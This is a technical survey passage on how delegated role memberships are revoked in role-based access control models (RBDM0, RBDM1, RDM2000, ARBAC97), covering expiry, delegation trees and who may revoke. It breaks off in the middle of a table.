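# Revoking Delegated Roles in RBDM0, RDM2000 and ARBAC97

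## Roles, delegated roles and what revocation removes

Role-based access control (RBAC) controls what people may do in a computer system through roles, which stand for job functions such as teller or project lead. An organisation attaches permissions to each role and makes people members of the roles that match their work. With delegation, someone who already holds a role makes a colleague a member too, usually to cover an absence or share a task. Revocation removes that membership by deleting one record. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding who may order the removal and which other memberships should be removed with it.

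The idea of attaching permissions to roles dates from the multi-user systems of the 1970s. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn gave it a formal model in 1992, according to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US standards agency NIST. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the family of models now known as RBAC96, on which every model discussed below builds. A merged version of the two lines of work became a US national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012. By 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under RBAC.

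A role's permissions tend to change slowly, while its members change more often. For this reason, an earlier NIST study of 28 organisations, which the 1996 paper cites, found it desirable to let administrators add and remove members without also letting them redefine the role.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

RBAC96 starts from four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A user is a human being, although *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1997) notes that the concept could include robots and software agents. A permission is an approval to do something to one or more objects, such as reading a file or crediting an account. The model has no permissions that forbid actions. It handles prohibitions through separate constraints, such as a rule that nobody may belong to both the purchasing and the accounts-payable role.

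Two relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user-assignment relation, is a set of pairs (user, role). It records who belongs to which role.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission-assignment relation, is a set of pairs (permission, role). It records what each role allows.

UA and PA are both many-to-many, and no relation links users directly to permissions. Bob can approve a design only if, for some role r, UA contains (Bob, r) and PA contains (approve design, r). Deleting (Bob, r) from UA removes the permissions that Bob held only through r. It doesn't affect PA or the other members of r. In all the models considered here, revoking a role from a user means deleting a user-role pair.

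Roles usually form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles junior to it. The notation x ≥ y means that role x is senior to role y or is the same role. This relation is a partial order, so every role inherits its own permissions, inheritance passes down through any number of levels, and no two distinct roles inherit from each other. Two roles may be incomparable, with neither senior to the other.

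*The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) illustrates this with an engineering department, an example that later papers on delegation borrowed. Every employee belongs to E, and everyone in the department belongs to ED. Project 1 has an engineer role, E1. Two incomparable roles, production engineer (PE1) and quality engineer (QE1), are senior to E1. The project lead (PL1) is senior to both, and the director (DIR) is senior to every other role. A second project has the same structure.

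Membership in such a hierarchy comes in two forms. A user u is an explicit member of role x if the pair (u, x) is in UA. The same user is an implicit member of x if (u, x′) is in UA for some role x′ senior to x. With four people placed in the department, and the second project left aside, the memberships are these:

| User | Explicit member of | Implicit member of |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | DIR | PL1, PE1, QE1, E1, ED, E |
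| Alice | PL1 | PE1, QE1, E1, ED, E |
| Bob | PE1 | E1, ED, E |
| Dan | E1 | ED, E |

The system stores only the middle column. It works out the right-hand column from UA and the hierarchy, so an administrator cannot delete an implicit membership directly. An implicit membership ends when the user no longer has an explicit membership in any role above that one. A user can also be both an explicit and an implicit member of the same role, as Bob would be if an administrator added the pair (Bob, E1).

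To use a role, a member must activate it in a session. In each session, one user activates some of the roles of which he or she is an explicit or implicit member, and gets the permissions of those roles and of the roles junior to them. Alice can do routine work in a session with only E1 active and open another with PL1 when she has to act as project lead. The purpose is least privilege, the principle that a task should run with no more authority than it needs. She can activate and deactivate roles during a session, but the session's user cannot change.

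### Assigning a role and delegating one

Suppose Alice goes on leave and Bob is to stand in for her as project lead. The pair (Bob, PL1) must then be in UA, and there are two ways to add it.

The first goes through an administrator. RBAC96 strictly separates administrative roles, whose permissions authorise changes to relations such as UA, from the ordinary roles that people use for their work. In the engineering department, a department security officer (DSO) manages the roles between ED and DIR. The can_assign relation limits that authority. Each entry names an administrative role, a prerequisite condition that the new member must satisfy, and a range of roles. The entry for the DSO role allows its members to assign anyone who belongs to ED to any role above ED and below DIR. Dorothy, a member of DSO, activates that role and assigns Bob to PL1, which she can do without being a member of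 PL1 herself.

Alice has no administrative role, and RBAC96 does not let an ordinary role change UA, so without further rules she would have to ask Dorothy. A delegation model adds the missing rule in a relation called can_delegate. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2001) defines each entry in this relation as (r, cr, n). An entry allows a member of r, or of a role senior to r, to delegate r or a role junior to it to any user who meets the prerequisite condition cr. The number n limits how many successive delegations can follow from one person to the next. For example, the paper's sample entry (PL1, E1, 2) allows Alice to make Bob a member of PL1 because Bob already belongs to E1.

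Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that delegation is a form of user assignment, since it also makes the recipient a member of the role. The two acts differ in the authority they require. The security officer must activate an administrative role, whereas the delegator activates an ordinary one. An original member is a user whom an administrator assigned to the role, and a delegated member is a user to whom another member delegated it.

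For Bob, the immediate effect is the same by either route. He becomes an explicit member of PL1 and keeps PE1, the supporting role that made him eligible. He also becomes an implicit member of QE1, a role he had never held, because PL1 is senior to it. Deleting (Bob, PL1) later removes his membership of both PL1 and QE1, but he keeps PE1, and with it E1, ED and E.

Assignment by an administrator and delegation by a user rest on different grounds, and this matters for revocation. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer insist that an administrator never grants a role at personal whim. Dorothy assigns Bob because the organisation needs a project lead. If she later leaves the DSO role, that need remains, so Bob's membership should remain too, and whoever takes over her duties can end it. Alice's delegation is more personal, because Bob acts on her behalf and his claim to the role derives from hers.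 If she loses PL1, it is no longer obvious that he should keep it, so a delegation model needs a rule for this case.

In *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (2003), Zhang, Ahn and Chu use the example of a police department to explain why ordinary members should be able to delegate roles. The department's director coordinates two projects that run around the clock, and wants to delegate some responsibilities to an officer on one of them and let that officer delegate parts of those responsibilities to staff. If a security officer had to enter every such change, they argue, real-time collaboration would become difficult if not impossible. They acknowledge that users who can delegate roles may expose information to the wrong people, so their prototype logs every delegation and revocation. They also exclude administrative roles from the scheme, because delegating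 those would make the spread of ordinary roles hard to control.

### The four models

ARBAC97, the earliest of the three models, uses RBAC to administer RBAC. A large enterprise may have thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, too many for a small central team to manage, so the model divides the work among administrative roles while a chief security officer keeps control of broad policy. It has three parts: URA97 for assigning users to roles, PRA97 for assigning permissions to roles, and RRA97 for building the role hierarchy. Only URA97 directly concerns taking a role away from a user. Ravi Sandhu and Venkata Bhamidipati defined URA97 in 1997 and implemented it on an Oracle database, and the full ARBAC97 model appeared in 1999.

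ARBAC97 is a model of administration and gives an ordinary member no way to pass a role to a colleague. It is relevant here because the delegation models borrow so much from it. Zhang and colleagues state that their work borrows role-assignment mechanisms, including the prerequisite condition, from ARBAC97's URA97 component. The distinction between explicit and implicit members, in the form given above, also comes from URA97, as do the terms weak and strong revocation. Weak revocation removes a user's explicit membership in one role only, while strong revocation removes the user from that role and every role senior to it. In one of the later models, however, strong revocation runs down the hierarchy instead of up.

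In October 2000, Barka and Sandhu presented RBDM0 in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, describing it as the first attempt to model role-based delegation between users. They deliberately kept the model simple, with no role hierarchy. Only original members of a role can delegate it, so a recipient cannot pass it on, and they can delegate only the whole role. The model also omits sessions, so it cannot specify what happens to a recipient who is using the role when it is revoked. Their examples come from a university, where a professor might delegate to a secretary or a teaching assistant but not to a student, and a chairperson returning from a trip needs to take back what other professors held in the meantime.

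Longhua Zhang, Gail-Joon Ahn and Bei-Tseng Chu presented RDM2000 in May 2001 and published the extended account, with the police prototype, in August 2003. They added role hierarchies and multistep delegation, in which a recipient can delegate in turn. A member can also delegate part of a role by choosing a junior one. Their main complaint about RBDM0 was that it listed original and delegated members but had no formal relation showing which membership gave rise to which. The complaint is fair, since a system needs that record to follow a role from person to person.

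RBDM1 appeared last, in 2004, although Barka and Sandhu had announced it in the RBDM0 paper. *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)* extends their first model to role hierarchies. A member is either original or delegated, and either explicit or implicit, which makes four combinations. Frank, for example, is an original implicit member of PL1, and under RBDM1 he may delegate that role just as Alice may.

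| Model | Main publication | Who makes the user a member | Roles | Can a recipient pass the role on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBAC97 | 1999 | An administrator | Hierarchical | Does not arise |
| RBDM0 | 2000 | An original member | Flat | No, except in a sketched extension |
| RDM2000 | 2001 and 2003 | An original or delegated member | Hierarchical | Yes, up to a set depth |
| RBDM1 | 2004 | An original member, explicit or implicit | Hierarchical | No |

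All three delegation models deal with temporary delegation between human beings. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* (Barka and Sandhu, December 2000), a survey of design choices, also describes permanent delegation, in which the recipient replaces the delegator for good. The delegator cannot revoke a permanent delegation and has to go to the security officer to get the role back.

### What a revocation has to settle

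The framework paper defines revocation as a delegating user taking away the privileges that he or she delegated. Zhang and colleagues (2003) also allow it to mean a return to the state before the delegation. These two readings give different results once the delegated role has been passed on. Suppose that Alice delegated PL1 to Bob for two weeks, that Bob delegated it to Dan, and that Alice comes back early while Bob is logged in and working as project lead. Under the first reading, revocation is complete once Bob is out of the role, but under the second, Dan has to lose it too. A complete revocation rule has to cover five questions about a case like this.

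1. When does it happen? The two weeks can simply run out, or someone can end the delegation sooner.
2. Who may order it? Under grant-dependent revocation only Alice can. Under grant-independent revocation someone else can act too, which helps if Bob is misusing the role and Alice cannot be reached.
3. Which of Bob's memberships go? He holds PL1 by delegation and PE1 by assignment, and other roles follow from each. Another project lead may also have delegated PL1 to him separately.
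4. What happens to Dan, who received the role from Bob and may never have dealt with Alice?
5. When does access actually stop? Deleting (Bob, PL1) corrects the record of who belongs to the role, but Bob already has PL1 active in an open session.

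## Recording a delegation and setting its expiry

When Alice delegates PL1 to Bob, the system needs to store only the pair (Bob, PL1) for him to work as project lead. Taking the role away may require more information, because the revocation rules may depend on where his membership came from, and the membership expires automatically only if it has an end date. If the system doesn't record these details when Alice delegates the role, they won't be available later.

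### The record in RBDM0

RBDM0 divides the user-assignment relation UA into two parts. UAO holds the original assignments, which an administrator made, and UAD holds the delegated ones:

- UA = UAO ∪ UAD
- UAO ∩ UAD = ∅

The second line means that nobody can be both an original and a delegated member of the same role at once. Only original members, those in UAO, can delegate the role or remove someone from it. The split makes no difference to Bob's daily work.

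An entry in UAD is still only a user-role pair, so it doesn't record that Alice made the delegation. The pair is enough for the rules Barka and Sandhu chose, because any original member of a role may remove any delegated member of it. If Dave, a second project lead, wants to remove Bob, the system only has to confirm that (Dave, PL1) is in UAO and (Bob, PL1) is in UAD. Bob cannot delegate the role further, so there are no later memberships to trace. The other way for a delegation to end is a timeout, which doesn't require the delegator's name either.

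The pair is no longer enough if only the delegator may revoke. Barka and Sandhu discuss this grant-dependent rule as an extension. The system would have to keep track of each delegator, which they call especially cumbersome with many users. It would also have to handle several people delegating the same role to one recipient, and recipients who lose their supporting role.

### The delegation relation in RDM2000

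Zhang and colleagues keep UAO and UAD and add the missing link, a relation called DLGT. Each entry connects two user assignments:

((u, r), (u′, r′)) ∈ DLGT

This means that user u, acting in role r, delegated role r′ to user u′. Alice's delegation becomes ((Alice, PL1), (Bob, PL1)).

The tuple does not include the delegation's constraints, such as a time limit. When Alice delegates, the system checks that Bob satisfies the prerequisite condition, but DLGT does not record the supporting role, which is the one whose membership satisfied it. If Bob later loses that membership, nothing in the relation connects the loss to PL1.

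Three functions read the record:

- Prior(u, r) returns the assignment from which (u, r) was delegated. For an original assignment it returns nothing.
- Path(u, r) applies Prior repeatedly and returns the whole line back to the original assignment.
- Depth(u, r) gives the number of delegations along that line, so an original assignment has depth 0.

Prior can return a single answer because of a simplifying assumption that nobody can delegate a role to a user who is already a member of it. While Alice's delegation to Bob is in force, the system would reject one from Dave to Bob. This keeps the record a tree, but it also leaves Bob without a second delegation if Alice's ends.

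The police department's two projects serve as the worked example. Each has a project lead role (PL1, PL2) and, junior to it, a collaborator role (PC1, PC2) for outsiders who need the project's information. John, who holds the director role (DIR), delegates PL1 to Cathy and PC2 to David. Cathy then delegates PC1 to Mark and to Lewis. DLGT now has four entries:

- D1: ((John, DIR), (Cathy, PL1))
- D2: ((Cathy, PL1), (Mark, PC1))
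- D3: ((Cathy, PL1), (Lewis, PC1))
- D4: ((John, DIR), (David, PC2))

All four go back to John's original assignment, so together they form one delegation tree:

```
(John, DIR)               depth 0
├── (Cathy, PL1)          depth 1   by D1
│   ├── (Mark, PC1)       depth 2   by D2
│   └── (Lewis, PC1)      depth 2   by D3
└── (David, PC2)          depth 1   by D4
```

Path(Mark, PC1) is the list (Mark, PC1), (Cathy, PL1), (John, DIR). Reading the tree upwards from Mark shows whose authority his membership rests on, and reading downwards from Cathy shows who depends on her. RBDM0's two sets could list the same five people and their roles, but not who delegated to whom.

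Each node represents a role assignment, not a person. If Cathy also held a role in the second project, that membership would be a separate node, perhaps in another tree, and revoking PL1 would not affect it.

### Limits on depth and width

The number n in can_delegate(r, cr, n) limits the depth of the tree. Before each delegation, the system checks that the delegator's depth is less than n. With n = 2, John (depth 0) and Cathy (depth 1) can delegate, but Mark (depth 2) cannot. Setting n = 1 gives single-step delegation, the only kind in RBDM0.

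Because Cathy acts in PL1, the system tests her request against the DIR entries for PL1 or a role junior to it. It does not use the entry that authorised John. If the PL1 entry has n = 4, a chain of PL1 delegations below Cathy can therefore run to depth 4, even though John's entry had n = 2. If several entries fit a request, only one needs to permit it.

A depth limit also does not restrict width, the number of people at each level. With n = 1, John could still delegate PC1 to 500 officers if they met the prerequisite condition. If everyone who may delegate does so to ten colleagues, a tree of depth 2 contains 10 + 100 = 110 delegated memberships, and a tree of depth 3 contains 1,110. Zhang and colleagues concede that a depth limit alone does not tightly control the spread of a role.

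They therefore add a yes/no option, which the delegator sets on each delegation. If the delegator chooses no, the recipient cannot delegate the role, even if n allows it. Mark and Lewis would never have entered the tree if John had chosen no for Cathy. In the example where each person delegates to ten colleagues, the tree of depth 2 shrinks from 110 memberships to 20 if the person at the root chooses yes for only one recipient.

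The option leaves fewer recipients at the lower levels, but John can still choose as many direct recipients as he likes. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present it as a restriction on width.

To limit the width of the delegation tree, a system has to count recipients. *A delegation model for extended RBAC* (Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues, 2010) attaches conditions, called contexts, to the permission to delegate. One context counts how many current delegations of a role one person has made and compares the total with a maximum that the administrator sets. In the paper's university example, the head of department may delegate that role to only one professor at a time. With at most m recipients per delegator and a maximum depth of n, the tree can hold no more than m + m² + … + mⁿ delegated memberships, which is two when m = 1 and n = 2.

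### Expiry in RBDM0

Every delegation in RBDM0 has a duration, which the delegator chooses. The model includes a function that maps each delegated assignment in UAD to exactly one duration in the set T. When the duration runs out, the system revokes the membership automatically. An original member can still end the delegation sooner.

Barka's 2002 dissertation gives the example T = <10.2, 1300, 24>. The delegation starts on 2 October at 13:00 and lasts 24 hours, so the recipient loses the role at 13:00 on 3 October. This happens even if the delegator and the security officer are both away, which is the dissertation's reason for having durations.

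In their original paper, Barka and Sandhu list two advantages of timeouts. The revocation triggers itself, and nobody has to keep track of the delegator. They also list three drawbacks:

- Timeouts by themselves are not enough to ensure security.
- Without some other form of tracking, a recipient can misuse the role until the time is up and do great harm.
- The delegator may set the period too long or too short.

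The dissertation explains that if the delegation period is too long, the recipient can keep using permissions after the need has passed, and if it is too short, the recipient may not be able to finish the task.

Not having to track the delegator is an advantage only while each recipient has one delegation of the role. Suppose Alice delegates PL1 to Bob for a day and Dave delegates it to him for a week. UAD is a set, so it can contain (Bob, PL1) only once, and the function gives that pair only one duration. The model has no rule for choosing between the day and the week.

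### Expiry as a scheduled revocation

RDM2000 handles expiry with its Rule 10:

der_can_revoke_auto_expire(u, r, rvk_opt) ← expires(duration(u, r))

The part after the arrow is the condition. Once the duration attached to (u, r) has expired, the system may revoke that assignment by the scheme rvk_opt. The delegator must choose this scheme when setting the duration, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe expiry as a scheduled user revocation. Alice must therefore decide when she sets the duration what should happen when it expires, including what happens to anyone Bob has passed the role to by then.

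The duration is optional, and a delegation without one is permanent unless somebody revokes it. Unlike a permanent delegation in Barka and Sandhu's framework, it lets Alice keep her own membership in PL1. Making delegations permanent by default is risky because a delegator who forgets to enter a duration hands over the role indefinitely, which cannot happen in RBDM0.

The police prototype includes an example of scheduled revocation. On 24 December 2001 Deloris Alston, a project lead, delegated the participant officer role (PO1) to Daniel Cunius, a reserve officer who had joined her team for 30 days. Her request set the duration to 30, allowed further delegation, and chose weak non-cascading grant-dependent revocation (WNDR). The rule engine authorised the request because Deloris was at depth 0, an entry for PL1 with n = 2 covered reserve officers, and there was no conflict of roles or users.

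The 30 days ended on 23 January 2002. Under WNDR, the position after that date is as follows:

| Membership | After day 30 |
|---|---|
| Daniel in PO1, delegated by Deloris | Ends |
| Daniel in the roles junior to PO1 | Ends, unless he also holds them in another way |
| Daniel as a reserve officer | Continues |
| Daniel in any role senior to PO1 that he has received since | Continues, because the scheme is weak |
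| Anyone to whom Daniel delegated PO1 | Continues, because the scheme is non-cascading |

The last row can cause a problem because it allows further delegation. Daniel could pass PO1 on if a can_delegate entry covered his request. Suppose he delegates it to another reserve officer on day 20 and leaves the duration blank. Ten days later, Daniel's 30-day delegation from Deloris expires and he loses the role, but his colleague keeps it with no end date.

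Zhang and colleagues suggest that after a non-cascading revocation, the revoking user might become the delegator of anyone to whom the removed user had delegated the role. Deloris would then be the colleague's delegator and could revoke that delegation. But Rule 10 does not specify a revoking user, so it is unclear who would take over at expiry, and Deloris may not know that the colleague exists. If she had specified cascading revocation in her original request, both officers would have been removed.

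### Choosing the duration

Barka and Sandhu's warning about periods that are too long can be put in numbers. Let the duration be D, and suppose that misuse begins at a random moment within it, with every moment equally likely. If nobody intervenes, the misused role stays live for whatever time remains. That is anything from zero to D, and D/2 on average. Shorter durations reduce this exposure, but a task of length L then needs L/D delegations, of which all but the first are renewals. For a task of 30 days:

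| Duration of each delegation | Mean time a misused role stays live | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 0 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 2 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 29 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 719 |

Halving the mean exposure doubles the number of delegations. Their product is always L/2, here 15 days, so no row is better on arithmetic alone. The right choice depends on how much damage an hour of misuse could do and how much work a renewal takes.

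The table's figures can understate how long misuse lasts. A recipient who meant to misuse the role from the start has the full period D, not half of it. The figures also hold only if the delegator notices the misuse before renewing. If Alice approves each request without checking, or a script does it for her, the misuse continues from one period into the next and the short duration does not limit it.

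### Limits on when and how long a member can use a role

A delegation's duration is measured in calendar time, whether or not the recipient uses the role. Temporal role models offer finer limits, but they cover role assignment by administrators rather than delegation by members.

The first was TRBAC (Temporal-RBAC), which Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari introduced in *TRBAC* (2001). It works by switching roles on and off. For example, a company can enable its part-time staff role only on working days between 9:00 and 13:00. Outside those hours, members still belong to the role but cannot activate it. A trigger can link one role to another, so that a night nurse's role becomes available whenever the night doctor's does.

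These limits apply to the role and so to all its members. Disabling PL1 at night would stop both Bob and Alice from using it. The one exception in TRBAC is for emergencies, when a security officer can temporarily bar a single user from activating a role. This would suspend Bob without deleting his membership.

A generalised version, GTRBAC, moves the time limit to the individual member. *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of an automated hospital. A patient belongs to the maternity role from 1 to 20 December, and a part-time nurse may hold the day-duty role for three hours after a particular colleague has activated it.

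*A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) uses a timeline to show how time limits on a user's assignment to a role combine with time limits on the role itself. With clock times added, a role might be enabled from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00, and a user might be assigned to it from 10:00 to 16:00. The user can activate the role only when these periods overlap, from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 16:00.

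GTRBAC can also limit how long a role is active. It can cap a user's total active time in a role or the length of each activation.

The first kind, applied to delegation, would let Alice give Bob the role for two weeks but limit him to ten hours of active use. This would leave less time for misuse without adding renewals. It would not help against harm that takes a minute, and Bob might run out of hours before he finished the work.

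### Delegations that outlast their parent

When a recipient can delegate a role further, limiting each delegation to a fixed duration does not stop the second from outlasting the first. Suppose Alice delegates PL1 to Bob for the dissertation's 24 hours, starting at 13:00 on 2 October, in a model that allows a second step. At 12:00 on 3 October, Bob delegates PL1 to Dan for another 24 hours. Bob's membership ends an hour later, but Dan's runs until 12:00 on 4 October, 47 hours after Alice's delegation began.

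Alice meant to delegate the role for one day, but under a non-cascading scheme it stays delegated for almost two. If Dan also delegates it for 24 hours in his own last hour, the next recipient keeps PL1 until hour 70. In general, a chain of n such delegations lasts 23n + 1 hours. This formula assumes that everyone chooses 24 hours, but Bob could have chosen a year.

The obvious remedy is for the system to end each new delegation at the time the delegator asked for or when the delegator's own membership ends, whichever comes first. Dan would then get one hour.

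RBDM0, RBDM1 and RDM2000 all lack such a rule. The case cannot arise in RBDM0 and RBDM1, because a recipient cannot delegate. Barka and Sandhu's sketch of a two-step RBDM0 adds a third set of assignments, for second-step recipients, but no durations for them. The dissertation leaves out multistep temporary delegation as too complicated.

RDM2000 is the only one of these three models with both multistep delegation and expiry, but none of its eleven rules compares the recipient's duration with the delegator's. In the prototype, the delegator's request includes the duration, but the query sent to the rule engine contains only the two users, the two roles and the yes/no option, so the engine authorises Bob's delegation to Dan without using the duration.

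RDM2000 does offer the cascading scheme. If Alice chooses it when she sets Bob's duration, Dan loses the role when Bob does, at hour 24. For Alice, the result is the same as with a cap, provided she thinks of it in advance. Dan is worse off than with a cap because he was promised a full day and gets an hour.

The contextual model of Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues comes closer to a cap. In it, a delegated permission carries a context, which may be a period or some other condition. For example, a professor can let an assistant open the students' marks only between 19 March and 19 April, or only while the assistant is in the professor's office. One sample rule lets users delegate a permission only under the same context in which they hold it, so the assistant could not give a colleague access beyond 19 April.

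The model also restricts the right to delegate further. If the head of department lets the director delegate the headship during the head's vacation, the director can pass that right on only with the same vacation condition and fewer delegation steps remaining.

Neither restriction covers membership of a whole role. The record of a delegated role contains the delegator, the recipient and the role, but no context. A professor who receives the headship during the vacation therefore keeps it after the head returns, until somebody deletes the record.

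## Deciding who may revoke a delegated role

A delegation can expire on its own, but ending it early requires authority, and the models differ on who has it. Any original member of the role can revoke a delegation in RBDM0, only the delegator can in RBDM1, and administrators can in URA97. RDM2000 lets an organisation choose between two rules for each role, but the published account describes one of them inconsistently.

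### Any original member of the role

RBDM0 allows any original member of a role to remove any delegated member, which is a form of grant-independent revocation. Barka and Sandhu chose it partly for simplicity and partly for speed. If Bob misuses PL1, any project lead can remove him immediately, without waiting for Alice or for the timeout. They see a drawback in that original members may come into conflict, because Dave may remove someone whom Alice wanted to keep.

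RBDM0 has a can-delegate relation but no can-revoke relation. The organisation has to state which roles can be delegated to holders of which other roles, but a revocation involves only the delegated role, and UAO already lists the people with authority over it. Under this rule, Alice cannot remove Dave, because he is an original member like her, and Bob cannot remove anyone.

The grant-independent rule helps only if the role has several original members. One of Barka and Sandhu's examples is a chairperson who delegates the role to other professors before going away. If the department has a single chairperson, UAO contains one name for that role, and nobody else can end the delegation early. The rule then has the same effect as a grant-dependent one.

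### Only the delegator

Barka and Sandhu discuss grant-dependent revocation as an extension to RBDM0. They expect it to make revocation easier to control and to eliminate conflict between original members, since one original member can no longer revoke another's delegation. However, a recipient can misbehave for a long time before anyone intervenes.

Barka and Sandhu made this the standard rule in RBDM1, following classical discretionary access control, in which the owner of a resource decides who may use it. Alice acts as an owner of PL1 because she is an original member, so she delegates and revokes the role at her own discretion. They add that the rule lets her track and control what her delegate does.

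The rule restricts even users senior to the delegator in the role hierarchy. Frank, the director, has every permission of PL1 and could have delegated the role to Bob himself, but once Alice has delegated it, Frank cannot remove Bob. Barka and Sandhu's reason is that Frank's role is not the actual delegator, which restates the rule more than it defends it. Alice's ownership can explain why she may revoke, but it doesn't explain why her director may not. Barka and Sandhu acknowledge that only the delegator can then protect against a badly behaved recipient, and that letting other original members revoke would reduce the risk.

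RBDM1 also lacks the record of the delegator that its rule requires. Its formal definition adds only a role hierarchy to the sets of RBDM0, so a system built exactly to that definition could not determine whether Alice or Dave was entitled to remove Bob.

PBDM0, the basic version of the model in *PBDM* (Zhang, Oh and Sandhu, 2003), has a similar rule with a more serious weakness. It lets users delegate single permissions as well as whole roles. The delegator creates a temporary role, puts the chosen permissions into it and makes the recipient a member. Only the creator can delete the role, and security administrators can neither manage nor monitor its membership. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu warn that a malicious user could therefore pass high-level permissions to a low-level user without an administrator noticing.

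### An administrator, whoever made the assignment

URA97 controls revocation through the relation can_revoke. An entry (x, Y) allows members of the administrative role x, or of an administrative role senior to x, to remove any user from any role in the range Y, regardless of who assigned the user.

Sandhu and colleagues justify this by contrast with discretionary systems, where if two owners have each granted Bob a permission and only one withdraws the grant, Bob keeps the permission. In RBAC, they argue, Bob belongs to a role because the organisation needs him in it. If two administrators have both assigned him to a role and he later moves to another project, his membership ends because the circumstances that justified it have changed. It does not matter whether one of them removes him, or both, or a colleague who has taken over their work. UA fits this argument because it holds the pair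 (Bob, PL1) only once, however many administrators assigned it, so one deletion is enough to remove it.

The argument applies only partly to delegation. Alice chose Bob to act on her behalf, so her wishes count for more than an administrator's would. But the organisation still decides what a project lead may do and who may stand in for one. If Bob leaves the project or starts leaking designs, the organisation has a reason to remove him, and that reason is equally valid whether Alice, Dave or Dorothy revokes the role. RBDM0's rule fits this reasoning better than RBDM1's.

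In URA97, an administrator's power to revoke roles need not match their power to assign them, although the two match in the published examples. An organisation could, for instance, let an incident team remove people from roles it cannot assign.

Sandhu and colleagues also considered making the power to revoke depend on the user's other roles. Suppose Bob is moving from sales to engineering and keeps his sales roles for a while. A conditional entry could let engineering's security officer remove him from those roles, provided that he already belongs to engineering. The officer might do this if Bob spent too much time on sales work. If the sales officer had the reverse power, whichever officer acted first could end the membership on which the other's power depended. Sandhu and colleagues left such conditions out because it was unclear whether they would be useful.

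ARBAC97 has no delegated members, but an organisation could apply can_revoke to them, since delegated memberships are also pairs in UA. In RDM2000's police prototype, a security officer reviews the logs and may discover that a recipient is misusing a role, but none of the model's eleven rules authorises the officer to remove that recipient from it.

PBDM1, the second version of the permission-based model, lets administrators intervene. It splits each role into a regular part, whose permissions members cannot delegate, and a delegatable part. Suppose a project lead has delegated to an engineer the permission to change the schedule. If an administrator moves that permission into the regular part, the engineer loses it, and so does everyone else who received it from any project lead, because a temporary role may contain only permissions that its creator can delegate. The administrator can also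 remove the delegator from both parts of the role. Neither measure revokes the permission from one recipient without affecting the delegator's other delegations.

### The two relations in RDM2000

RDM2000 has two relations for revocation authority, can_revokeGD for grant-dependent revocation and can_revokeGI for grant-independent revocation. Each relation is a set of roles, so an organisation can choose a different rule for each role. Grant-dependent revocation is the default, so anyone who can delegate a role can also revoke it.

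Zhang and colleagues illustrate both relations with the police tree, in which John delegated PL1 to Cathy and PC2 to David, and Cathy delegated PC1 to Mark and Lewis. Their sample entries for the roles DIR and PL1 give these results:

| Relation | Revoking role | Who may revoke | Whom they may remove | Roles covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can_revokeGD | DIR | John | Cathy, David | DIR, PL1, PC2 |
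| can_revokeGD | PL1 | Cathy | Mark, Lewis | PC1 |
| can_revokeGI | DIR | John | Cathy, Mark, Lewis, David | DIR, PL1, PC1, PC2 |
| can_revokeGI | PL1 | John, Cathy | Mark, Lewis | PL1, PC1 |

Under the grant-dependent entries, John cannot revoke Mark's membership in PC1, although John is the director and the membership derives from his authority. Rule 6 lets user u, with role r active in a session, revoke r′ from u′ only if can_revokeGD contains r′ and (u, r) is the assignment from which u′ received r′. The last condition fails because prior(Mark, PC1) is (Cathy, PL1), while John's assignment is (John, DIR).

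John can still ask Cathy to remove Mark. If she refuses or doesn't answer, he has to revoke PL1 from Cathy herself, so she loses the role because of something Mark did. He can cascade the revocation, which removes Lewis along with Mark. Or he can revoke without cascading and then remove Mark, if the system makes him the delegator in Cathy's place.

The sample entries do not quite match the rule. In the table above, DIR and PL1 are the roles in which the revoking user acts, whereas Rule 6 looks up r′, the role that the recipient is to lose. If can_revokeGD contained only DIR and PL1, the rule would let John remove Cathy from PL1, but it would reject Cathy's request to remove Mark from PC1 and John's request to remove David from PC2, because neither PC1 nor PC2 is in the relation. Adding both roles to the relation fixes this. The mismatch probably arose in revision, because Zhang and colleagues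 listed revoked roles in the sample tables for the model's first version, as the rules require.

### Who could remove Mark

Grant-independent revocation is less clearly defined. In one passage of the 2003 paper, Zhang and colleagues let any original user of the delegating role revoke the delegation. Cathy delegated PC1 while acting in PL1, so any original member of PL1 could revoke that delegation. These members include Deloris, the project lead from the prototype example, and John, an implicit member through DIR. Cathy isn't one of them because she holds PL1 by delegation.

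Elsewhere in the paper, anyone earlier in the recipient's delegation path may revoke the role. In the sample entries, which follow this definition, Mark's path runs back through Cathy to John, so they may revoke his role but Deloris may not.

Rule 7, which is supposed to enforce the policy, matches neither description. It lets user u revoke role r′ from u′ if u has some role r active, can_revokeGI contains r′, and the recipient's path contains some assignment (u″, r″). The last condition is always true, because every delegated member's path contains at least one assignment. It also doesn't mention u, so the only requirement on u is to have a role active. Once can_revokeGI contains PC1, the rule as printed would therefore let any other user with an open session remove Mark, including Lewis and officers who work only on the second project.

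If the revoking user must be on the path, the last condition should require the path to contain (u, r) itself. If original members of the delegating role should have the power to revoke instead, the condition should require u to be an original member of the role in which the delegator acted.

The confusion seems to have arisen when the definitions changed after the 2001 version. In that version, Zhang and colleagues called revocation grant-dependent if anyone earlier in the path could order it, and grant-independent if any original user of the revoked role could. By 2003, only the immediate delegator could order grant-dependent revocation. The path test had moved into the grant-independent rule, where it no longer referred to the revoking user, although part of the text still described original members.

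The same request, to remove Mark from PC1, therefore has six possible answers:

| Definition | Who could remove Mark |
|---|---|
| Grant-dependent, 2001 | Cathy and John |
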